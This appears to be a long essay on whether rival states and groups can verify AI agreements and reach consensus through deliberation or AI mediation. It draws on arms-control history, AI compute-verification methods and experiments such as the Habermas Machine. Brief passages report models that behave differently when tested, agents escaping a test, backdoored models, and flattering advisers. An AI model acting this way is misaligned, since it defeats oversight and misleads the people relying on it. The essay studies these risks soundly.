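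Inspectors who can tell whether a laboratory is training a forbidden model may also learn how it trains its permitted ones. Suppose a state that keeps the agreement reveals secrets worth 0.5 to it, while a state that cheats turns the inspectors away and loses nothing. Keeping the agreement is then worth 1 + 2.5*p*, and the threshold returns to 2/3. If the secrets are worth 1, keeping the agreement makes sense only if the state is certain that its rival will keep it too.

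*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the usual reason states fail to limit their weapons is that monitoring thorough enough to show that a state complies often reveals enough to make it easier to attack. A state with more to hide also loses more from being monitored, even if it has been honest.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with uranium mining. His plan built on a report by American experts, who doubted that inspectors could police government-owned plants, because a lawful plant can secretly supply material for a bomb. If only the authority could own such plants, any national plant would be a violation, and nobody would have to guess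 its purpose. Baruch added penalties that no great power could veto.

The two governments disagreed about who would give up what first. The United States proposed to set up the control system in stages, and would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and oblige states to destroy the ones they had within three months, with controls to come later.

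Both plans dealt with the commitment problem by requiring the rival state to act first. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had the bomb. The foreigners would also have learned where Soviet industry was, which would have helped the United States choose bombing targets. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would have given up its monopoly before the Soviet government admitted inspectors, and would have had nothing left to bargain with if the Soviets refused.

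On 30 December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Smaller and more equal stages might not have prevented this failure. Inspection reduces the trust states need only if they prefer mutual restraint to having the weapon themselves, and it is doubtful that both the Soviet Union and the United States did in 1946. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives little reason to think that he would have traded it for any plan on offer. The Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, while the talks were going on.

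### The INF Treaty

The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991.

First, each side told the other how many missiles it had and where. Inspectors then visited the declared bases to check the numbers and watched crews burn, crush or blow up the missiles. They could also visit at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, to monitor what left the factories.

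The negotiators kept these inspections narrow. Each country could remove the nuclear device and guidance system before destroying a missile, so the other side's inspectors never needed to see how a warhead worked. The Votkinsk plant still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked much like part of a banned one, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine there to tell them apart without dismantling the missile. Banning these missiles altogether also made verification easier, because finding even one would show a violation, whereas a limit of 200 per side would have required inspectors to count them all.

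Greiner credits the treaty to the trust that the two leaders had developed, while Reagan liked to quote a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". These accounts can be reconciled, because agreeing to verification may have created some of the trust that historians now use to explain the treaty. Soviet governments had resisted intrusive inspection for decades, so accepting it was what Kydd calls a costly signal.

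Inspections could not prevent the collapse of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. They ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the American government accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Detecting a breach gave the Americans time to respond but no way to make Russia stop.

### What inspectors could check in AI development

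A trained AI model can be carried in a suitcase, but the equipment used to train it is hard to hide. The largest training runs use many thousands of specialized chips in data centres that need as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their cooling equipment. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start with their sales records and the chips' serial numbers.

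Rival states could also check where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away, though not what it is doing.

To check a training run, inspectors could ask the developer to save a copy of the model at regular intervals and hand over a digital fingerprint of each copy. They would later repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training, from one saved copy to the next, and see whether the results match. If the developer had falsified 5 of 100 stretches, an inspector who repeated ten would have a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one. Repeating all of them would take as much computing power as the original run. The records cover only the training that the developer declared, so they would be of little use unless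 the inspectors had also accounted for the chips that could run undeclared training.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, sets out six largely independent ways to check whether states are following rules on large-scale AI work. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance by combining these methods, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test some of the technology. A government deciding whether to sign an agreement this year can therefore count only on methods that already work against an adversary with a state's resources.

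Testing the finished model can reveal a dangerous ability, such as explaining how to make a pathogen, but a model that fails the test may still have that ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A developer could also cheat by submitting one model for testing and using another. The fingerprint would expose the switch only if inspectors could see what was running in the data centre.

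Inspectors would probably miss some things however good their equipment. A research idea that halves the computing power needed to train a model can be written on a page, and it would make a limit on computing power half as strict. Running a model to answer customers' questions also uses chips in much the same way as running it to generate practice answers for a new model to learn from, so a forbidden training run could look like ordinary commercial use.

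Both sides would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American designer of most leading chips, over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, after American politicians called for tracking features. Nvidia denied there were any backdoors. Chinese and American engineers would each have to be able to take a monitor apart, and it would still have to leak nothing about the models passing through it.

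The methods that rely on people need less new equipment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, as banks do with some of their supervisors. Anthropic committed to this at once, and in November Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators had started work. But they are checking an American company with its consent. It is hard to imagine Anthropic giving a Chinese team the same access, or a Chinese laboratory giving it to an American team, because such access would also be useful for spying.

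### From Geneva to the distillation dispute

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. The Americans arrived with high hopes, according to four attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. The Chinese delegates treated the danger of runaway AI as theoretical and soon turned to American export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

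Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* gives a less dramatic reason for the failure: the Americans wanted a technical discussion and the Chinese wanted a broader one. Seth Center, who led the American team, complained that Chinese diplomats stick too closely to a script. The participants who have described the talks on the record are American, so accounts of the Chinese side's reasons come mostly from the American side. Sullivan thought Chinese officials cared more about using AI in industry than about building the most powerful system. If so, loss of control would seem remote to them even if they did not suspect a trap.

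That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. No inspectors would check compliance, and it is hard to see what either country would gain by giving AI control of its arsenal.

The two governments held no further official AI talks until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. By then Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, had alarmed the American government. The two presidents agreed to restart the dialogue, but little came of it over the summer.

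On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American AI companies, probably with their government's knowledge. In this practice, called distillation, a laboratory asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which gives it much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. China's commerce ministry called this standard industry practice and threatened to retaliate if the United States punished Chinese companies. The two governments had never agreed on a rule about distillation, so they disagreed about both what counted as cheating and who had done it.

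### Who slows down first

Four days later Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His plan had three steps: evaluators inside companies, common limits within democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone could verify it. In the same essay he argued that democracies should keep their lead over China as large as possible, which would give them room to slow down.

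Chinese officials and state media objected to the second part. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that a state-run newspaper called the plan a "Cold War playbook". Reactive devaluation may explain some of this, but the threat to China was real. Amodei wanted to block sales of chip-making equipment to a country that already had, by one estimate, only about a seventh of America's computing power. If both countries then slowed down, China would do so while behind the United States.

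An account linked to Chinese state media said serious talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules bind its own companies. As in 1946, each side is asking the other to go first. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was more hopeful and thought the two presidents could settle the matter in a one-page document.

Trump rejected an AI slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". His adviser David Sacks contrasted AI with the nuclear agreements of the Cold War, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He was largely right about a general slowdown, since inspectors cannot yet check how fast a rival's research is moving. But he treated verification as all or nothing. An agreement could cover large data centres, which are much easier to find than research ideas, without covering the research itself.

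Some analysts think the United States could slow down somewhat without trust or inspectors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it, and the gap might hardly change. In the assurance game, this means the payoff of being betrayed was never as low as 0. The estimate is uncertain, though, and the article accepts that the United States would lose part of its lead if it limited training rather than release.

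In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that any lead would be large enough for the United States to relax. When she asked people in Washington how large it would have to be, nobody had a clear answer. Her evidence is a handful of conversations and a reading of public arguments, but it points to a difficulty for verification too, because a government can't decide how much inspection it needs if it can't say what it would lose if a rival cheated.

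On 30 November Amodei proposed American laws to slow AI down, including a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a powerful new model to improve its successors. He also repeated his call to block chips and chip-making equipment from reaching China, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and began a 14-day trial wait. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls even the best practice Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate".

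That week, senior Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong argued against a slowdown. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said development came first and regulators should restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory accident reports. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* adds that the experts favoured working with the United States on safety. They seem to object to the slowdown itself, so a better inspection system would not resolve their objection.

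### The incident channel and the Shenzhen meeting

After Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same sentence by sentence, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

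In mid-November the American government tightened its chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the change as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting round existing limits by renting computing power abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere that they know will give Chinese companies access to computing power above a set limit. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already provide more have 90 days to get a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

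National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers and owners are, and treat a failure to answer as a warning sign. Two months after Sacks said that nobody could verify an AI agreement with China, his own government was relying on companies to trace who used a few hundred chips overseas. The same records could help to verify a treaty. But Chinese officials are first encountering these methods as a way to shut out Chinese companies, which gives them a reason to distrust inspectors.

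The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They spoke for about an hour on subjects including Iran and farm exports, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He called this one of the main results of the trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

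The Chinese account is vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and says AI must always remain under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Trump said he and Xi both thought some minimal guardrails would be good. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026).

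Without definitions, the agreement could allow a commander to approve a whole operation in the morning and let software choose each target until nightfall, or it could require a commander to confirm every strike. A human would take part in both cases. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. Yonhap's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that on the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

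China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the chip rule if the two sides could not resolve the matter, but the presidents embraced in public and promised to cooperate more on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

Contacts between the two armed forces increased in the same weeks. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss avoiding dangerous encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A written agreement on preventing accidents was making slow progress. By early December the two presidents were preparing to meet again, at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month.

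### What distrust explains

People who think distrust is the main obstacle can point to similar fears among officials and experts in both countries. Amodei wants speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Xue Lan, who heads a Chinese state committee of AI experts, has said that models should not improve themselves continuously without humans. A Chinese regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. Yet the two countries have no joint rule on self-improving systems, and American officials suspect that China sends spies even to informal AI safety talks between academics.

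But Trump refuses to slow down because he wants to win, and Gao Wen because he puts development first. Even a perfect inspection system would not remove either reason. American officials want to stay ahead in computing power, and Chinese officials want the export controls lifted. Each side can understand what the other wants, so real conflict explains the chip dispute better than distrust does.

It also helps explain why China is reluctant to negotiate while it is behind. If China accepted limits now, the United States could later use its lead to demand more. American officials have the opposite fear, that China would accept limits until it caught up and then drop them. Inspectors could report that China had dropped the limits, but the report would come too late if the United States had already lost its lead.

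The governments agreed on the nuclear statement of 2024, the AI dialogue, the incident channel and, according to the American account, human involvement in military decisions, all while distrusting each other. This supports the view that groups can agree without trust, though only when neither side gains much by breaking the agreement. The incident channel is useful to both governments because each wants to know quickly whether an attack on its power grid came from a runaway program or from the other's army. The channel will be less reliable for accidents that embarrass the country where they happen, because nobody can check what a government leaves out.

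The military statement is the most vulnerable of the four to cheating. An army whose software picks targets without waiting for a human may win a battle against one that waits, so a state could benefit from a breach, and the other side might have no way to tell whether an officer had approved an attack.

None of these steps settles a value question that divided the two governments. Both already thought that humans should control nuclear weapons. They have not decided how much risk to accept for faster progress or who should have the strongest systems, and they disagree about what counts as a danger. In September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's intelligence service, listed the threats that AI poses to his country. They included cyberattacks, which American officials also fear, and threats to China's political and ideological security. The Chinese government wants an equal say in what counts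 as a threat. An inspector could measure how often a model criticizes the Communist Party, and both governments might accept the figure, but Chen would want it lower and many Americans would object to any rule that lowered it.

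## Can deliberation or AI mediation win over groups that distrust each other?

Inspectors can check whether a model follows an agreed rule, but the groups still have to decide what the rule should be. They can talk to each other or let a mediator look for terms both would accept. Either way, the participants have to agree, and then the members who did not take part, many of whom distrust the other side, have to accept the result. A church's negotiator might be persuaded during the talks, for example, while her congregation still rejects the agreement.

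### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from all over the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing politics. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, recruited them to resemble the electorate. They met in moderated groups of about 13, read arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. A control group of 844 people answered the same survey questions without attending.

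*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Democrats and Republicans started out sharply divided on 26 of the proposals. By Sunday the two parties' average positions had moved closer on 22 of them, and Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as statistically significant. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82 to 59 per cent.

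The parties sometimes moved closer mainly because one side shifted towards the other. Democrats became even more opposed to cutting refugee numbers, and the gap shrank only because Republicans moved further in the same direction. Republicans moved towards the Democratic position on all five of the divisive immigration proposals. On the economy, it was mostly Democrats who shifted towards the Republican position, and their support for a government savings bond for every newborn child fell from 62 to 21 per cent. A suspicious Republican who looked only at the immigration results might conclude that the organizers had set out to change Republican minds, and a suspicious Democrat could draw the equivalent conclusion from the economic results.

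The participants also came to dislike each other less. On a 0-to-100 warmth scale, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings barely changed. Those who started with the most extreme opinions warmed the most. But both ratings were still far below the 66 to 74 that participants gave their own parties, and people can like someone more without trusting her more. An earlier event of the same kind in Northern Ireland came closer to measuring trust. After deliberating, Protestants and Catholics each saw the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason.

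Participants in Dallas did not have to reach a joint decision. The organizers avoided votes and asked for opinions only in confidential questionnaires, so that participants would not feel pressure to go along with the group. This makes the changes of opinion more believable, but it also removes much of what makes a negotiation hard, since participants could not gain by exaggerating and did not have to rely on each other to keep an agreement. People who will fly to Dallas to discuss politics with strangers are probably also easier to persuade than those who would refuse.

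Most of the shift in opinion did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 ten months later. Across all the issues, the long-term difference from the control group seems to have vanished. The weekend did have a lasting effect on how people voted, which the researchers attribute to greater interest in politics.

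They argue that it doesn't matter if changes of opinion fade when a government only wants to know what informed citizens think while the arguments are fresh. Fading would be more of a problem for the churches and the civil-liberties federation, because delegates who signed a text in September and had drifted back to their old views by July would have to defend an agreement they no longer much liked.

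### People who were not in the room

Almost everyone affected by a decision about AI will have had no part in making it. Governments sometimes try to win these people over with a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who study an issue and recommend what to do. *Scaling Up* (Germann et al., 2022) tested whether such assemblies win over people who dislike the outcome.

In one experiment, 1,309 Irish adults read about an invented decision on a universal basic income of €200 a week. Ireland suited the experiment because about two thirds of its voters had heard of the country's real Citizens' Assembly. Every participant read that the decision went against their wishes. The accounts varied in whether an assembly had been involved, whether it had sided with the participant, and whether parliament or a referendum had made the final choice.

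Involving an assembly made the losers think better of the process, but mainly when the final decision followed the assembly's advice. Every participant lost, so an assembly helped mostly when it had also decided against them. People seem to find it easier to accept defeat when ordinary citizens who studied the question reached the same conclusion. Most of the benefit disappeared when the assembly had sided with the participants and politicians or voters overruled it.

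Governments often overrule assemblies. Germann et al. note that the French government rejected 53 per cent of the recommendations of a citizens' convention on climate and watered down or otherwise changed another 37 per cent, leaving about one in ten intact. If an assembly drafted a clause on contraception and the AI developer then rewrote it, the side that had liked the draft might give the developer no credit for consulting the assembly.

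People may also distrust the assembly itself. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (Már and Gastil) studied small citizens' panels in three American states and found that voters were on average either unsure about them or inclined to distrust them. People of colour trusted the panels more than white people did, and poor people trusted them more than rich people did. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (Germann), which reports another experiment with 1,308 people, again found that an assembly can make a decision seem substantially more legitimate. These results are compatible, because a decision can seem more legitimate with an assembly behind it and still not inspire much trust.

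Sceptics seem to care who sits in an assembly. Luxembourg's government convened a climate assembly in 2022, and people who had been neutral or opposed to such assemblies became more willing to accept its results when they learned that it fairly represented their own groups. Learning that their groups were not fairly represented made no difference, perhaps because they already expected that. Conservative churchgoers who assume that an assembly on AI will be full of secular graduates might therefore become more willing to accept its results if the membership list showed that people like them were fairly represented.

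All this evidence comes from surveys, in which people give up nothing by saying they accept a decision. Basic income is also a milder test than how an AI model should answer teenagers' questions about sex, because an Irish voter who loses on basic income may be annoyed about her taxes but has little reason to think that the winners despise her religion.

### Ratings that count across camps

Assemblies are slow and involve few people. Some websites try to find points of agreement among large numbers of users with a bridging algorithm, which favours items liked by people who usually disagree with each other. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. If X simply counted the ratings, the larger political camp could get its notes shown and keep its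 opponents' notes hidden.

X instead fits a formula to the ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term accounts for people who call nearly everything helpful. The last part, a product, captures partisanship by raising the predicted rating when the rater and the note lean the same way and lowering it when they lean in opposite directions. The note term is the approval that remains after accounting for both. X shows a note to everyone only if its note term is high enough.

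Suppose 900 supporters of the churches and 100 supporters of the federation rate three notes as helpful (1) or not helpful (0). Assume the overall mean is 0.5 and every rater term is 0. The viewpoint is +1 for the churches' supporters and −1 for the federation's.

| Note | Churches' supporters who find it helpful | Federation's supporters who find it helpful | All raters | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
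|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 100% | 60% | 96% | 0.2 | 0.3 |

For note A, the formula predicts a rating of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from the churches' supporters and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from the federation's supporters, which matches their actual ratings. Partisanship accounts for all of A's support, so its note term is 0. If the cut-off were 0.25, notes B and C would appear and A would not, even though more people liked A than B. Adding another 9,000 church supporters would not change that. As note C shows, the two camps don't have to like a note equally, as long as enough people in both approve.

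The software infers raters' viewpoints from the pattern of who agrees with whom, without labels for which camp each rater belongs to. Its fitting procedure is designed to attribute support to a shared viewpoint where possible. X publishes the code and the ratings, so a suspicious outsider can rerun the calculation.

This strictness means most notes never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined about 1.7 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that X had shown fewer than one in ten to ordinary users. The average wait for notes that did appear fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, looked at 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election. For 74 per cent of them, volunteers had written accurate notes that most users never saw.

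Delay also makes published notes less effective. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues reported in 2025 that attaching a note to a misleading post cut later reposts by 46 per cent, but reduced reposts over the post's whole life by only about 12 per cent, because most of the sharing happened before the note arrived. Since July 2025 X has also let AI programs write notes. That may increase the supply, but people still have to rate the notes, and writing them faster does not make opposing camps agree sooner.

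People who see a community note have usually had no part in rating it, so their reactions show whether outsiders accept the result. In an experiment with 1,810 Americans, Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues found in 2024 that people across the political spectrum trusted community notes more than a plain warning that a post was misleading. This seemed to be mostly because the notes included an explanation, rather than because people especially trusted the crowd that had approved them.

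The main limit of a bridging algorithm in decisions about values is that it can only find agreement that already exists. Given a hundred draft clauses on how a model should behave, it might pick out the twenty that both the churches and the federation could accept, which would save months of meetings. But if every clause on assisted dying appealed to only one side, the algorithm would select none of them, and the model would still have to answer when someone asked about it. The algorithm also depends on people rating honestly. A patient group could rate like its opponents for a few months, until the software classified it as sharing their viewpoint, and then push through its own side's notes by making them appear to have support from both sides.

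### Public input to model constitutions

In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used a related method to write rules for an AI model. About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, sex, income and region, proposed rules and voted on each other's proposals through Polis, an online discussion tool. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

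Polis groups people by how they vote and looks for statements with support in every group. It multiplies the groups' estimated levels of support, so a statement that 90 per cent of both groups accept scores about 0.81, while one accepted by everybody in one group and 40 per cent of the other scores 0.4. The list of principles it produced for an AI model overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own constitution, and it emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The list left out statements that split the participants, including rival statements about whether the common good or individual liberty should come first.

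Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on its own rules. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. They gave similar answers to political survey questions. The public's model remained an experiment, but Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this work to the constitution of its commercial models. Anthropic employees decided how to merge and word the statements and what to use.

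In 2025, OpenAI similarly asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers to contested questions. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The participants' views mostly matched the document. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected some. For example, participants were more willing than OpenAI to let the models write political material tailored to particular audiences, but the company rejected this change because of the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion. The adopted changes went into the Model Spec, so their effect on the models depended on later training.

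Neither exercise gave the public a binding vote. Outside reviewers commented on Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, but the company also kept the final say there. OpenAI may well have been right about political persuasion, but if the Irish results carry over to companies, people who see a developer follow only the advice it likes will not find its decisions much more legitimate than before.

These projects also did not bring organized opponents together. Participants answered for themselves, and none had to explain a concession to a congregation or a board. The published results concern the participants and the models. Someone would still have to show the finished rules to church members who did not help make them and ask whether they would let their children use the model.

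### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator that tries to write a statement a whole group can support. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024 and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the winner of this simulated election. The members criticize the winning draft, the system revises it, and they choose between the versions.

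The studies involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, though the mediators were other participants, not professionals. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements also gave objectors' views somewhat more weight than their share of the group.

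This is good evidence that a machine can help strangers put common ground into words. We can infer little from it about distrust, because the participants had no history of broken promises between them and would not have to rely on each other later. Preferring a statement is also much easier than abiding by it.

Andrew Konya and colleagues worked with people who had far more reason for distrust. Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, they used language models and bridging methods in online dialogues among about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The participants produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84 per cent on each side supported. This shows that members of hostile peoples can agree on a text through such a process, even in wartime. But the participants were already committed to working for peace, and it is harder to know what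 their neighbours would have thought of the statements.

The two sides would also have to trust the mediator. The Habermas Machine writes the drafts and predicts who will like them, so a small bias in either step could tilt the result without any participant noticing. IFIT, an organization that works on conflict and political transitions, suggests in *Values in Conflict* (2026) that AI systems be scored on how they handle clashes of values. Under one criterion, a model gets 0 if it treats one side as irrational or backward, and 3 if it can argue in good faith for both. Other criteria cover whether the model identifies the clash, proposes concrete ways to resolve it and recognizes its own assumptions.

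Nobody has yet shown that such scores predict which mediators hostile groups will accept. The rubric's standard is equal treatment of "reasonable" opposing values, and groups that distrust each other often disagree about which values are reasonable. The churches and the federation could each score the same transcripts without seeing the other's scores. If the churches gave a mediator 3 for fairness and the federation gave it 1, they would know before the talks began that they needed a different mediator.

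### Advisers that each side can check

The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested a more ambitious use of AI. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he argued that rival groups could come to agree on disputed facts if each had an AI adviser it had good reason to trust.

Shulman starts from the fact that people reason badly when their side has a stake in the answer. Someone could instead train an AI to predict events and reward it only for accuracy. Experts could then examine its inner workings to distinguish what it represents as true from what it has learned to output. He expects that if left-wing and right-wing computer scientists did this separately, their systems would give the same answers. He compares this to geology, where scientists of every religion agree on how the continents moved although their creation stories conflict. Voters who could not follow the details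 would still see that rival camps had independently reached the same answers.

The advisers would have to be separate for this to work. Suppose each side's adviser gets a yes-or-no question wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 81 per cent of the time and both are wrong 1 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are right in almost 99 per cent of cases. If both advisers run on the same company's model and share all its errors, they always agree but are still wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the churches and the federation might mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

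Better facts would also help with disagreements about values, because people often defend a value with a claim that can be tested. Shulman mentions the old argument that letting women into a profession would be bad because they did not want to enter it, but if that were true, there was no reason to bar them. The churches may oppose frank answers about contraception partly because they believe such answers lead teenagers to have sex earlier. If both advisers said this was false, some church members might change their position. Others would still object because they think parents should have that conversation, a view no forecast can disprove.

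One objection is that the groups must first trust whoever built the advisers. Shulman points out that a company's model might recommend regulations that favor the company. Many Americans already doubt that AI companies will act responsibly. He answers that each faction should have people it trusts among those who build or audit the systems. Republicans might believe an unwelcome answer from Elon Musk's model, Grok, but dismiss the same answer from ChatGPT.

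That answer works best when the technology is old and so widely understood that anyone can train an adviser from a textbook. Shulman concedes that the early years, when one company or country is well ahead, are much harder. The side that is behind cannot build an adviser as good as its rival's. The leader may refuse to hand over its model, because its bargaining power comes from that model. If it did hand the model over, the model might contain a backdoor, meaning that it would behave normally until it received a certain code word. Governments cannot reliably find every deliberate flaw in ordinary software, and Shulman thinks backdoors in AI systems are also very difficult to find at present.

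Shulman suggests a partial way around this problem, in which the weaker side uses its own, less capable model to cross-examine the stronger one. This could work because checking an argument is often easier than thinking of it. Rules such as announcing a prediction before running an experiment could also make lying harder. China could then learn something from an American model it did not trust, though less than it would from a trusted one. The approach depends on the weaker model catching the stronger one's lies, and Shulman presents it as a line of research rather than a working method.

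In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, a post on his personal blog, Goldhaber hopes that people everywhere will eventually have such advisers and that each will know the others are getting similar advice. Players in an assurance game lack that shared knowledge. But he lists several ways the plan could fail. Advisers might flatter their users and harden their existing views. Companies might falsely claim to sell truthful AI, which he calls "truth-washing". And even when the advice is good, people might be unable to tell it from bad advice. He also warns that designing an adviser to reach a particular conclusion destroys the trust that would have made it useful.

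Most of these problems again raise the question of who does the checking. Church members who distrust their leaders, for example, would have little reason to believe an auditor those leaders chose.

### Trust inside the development team

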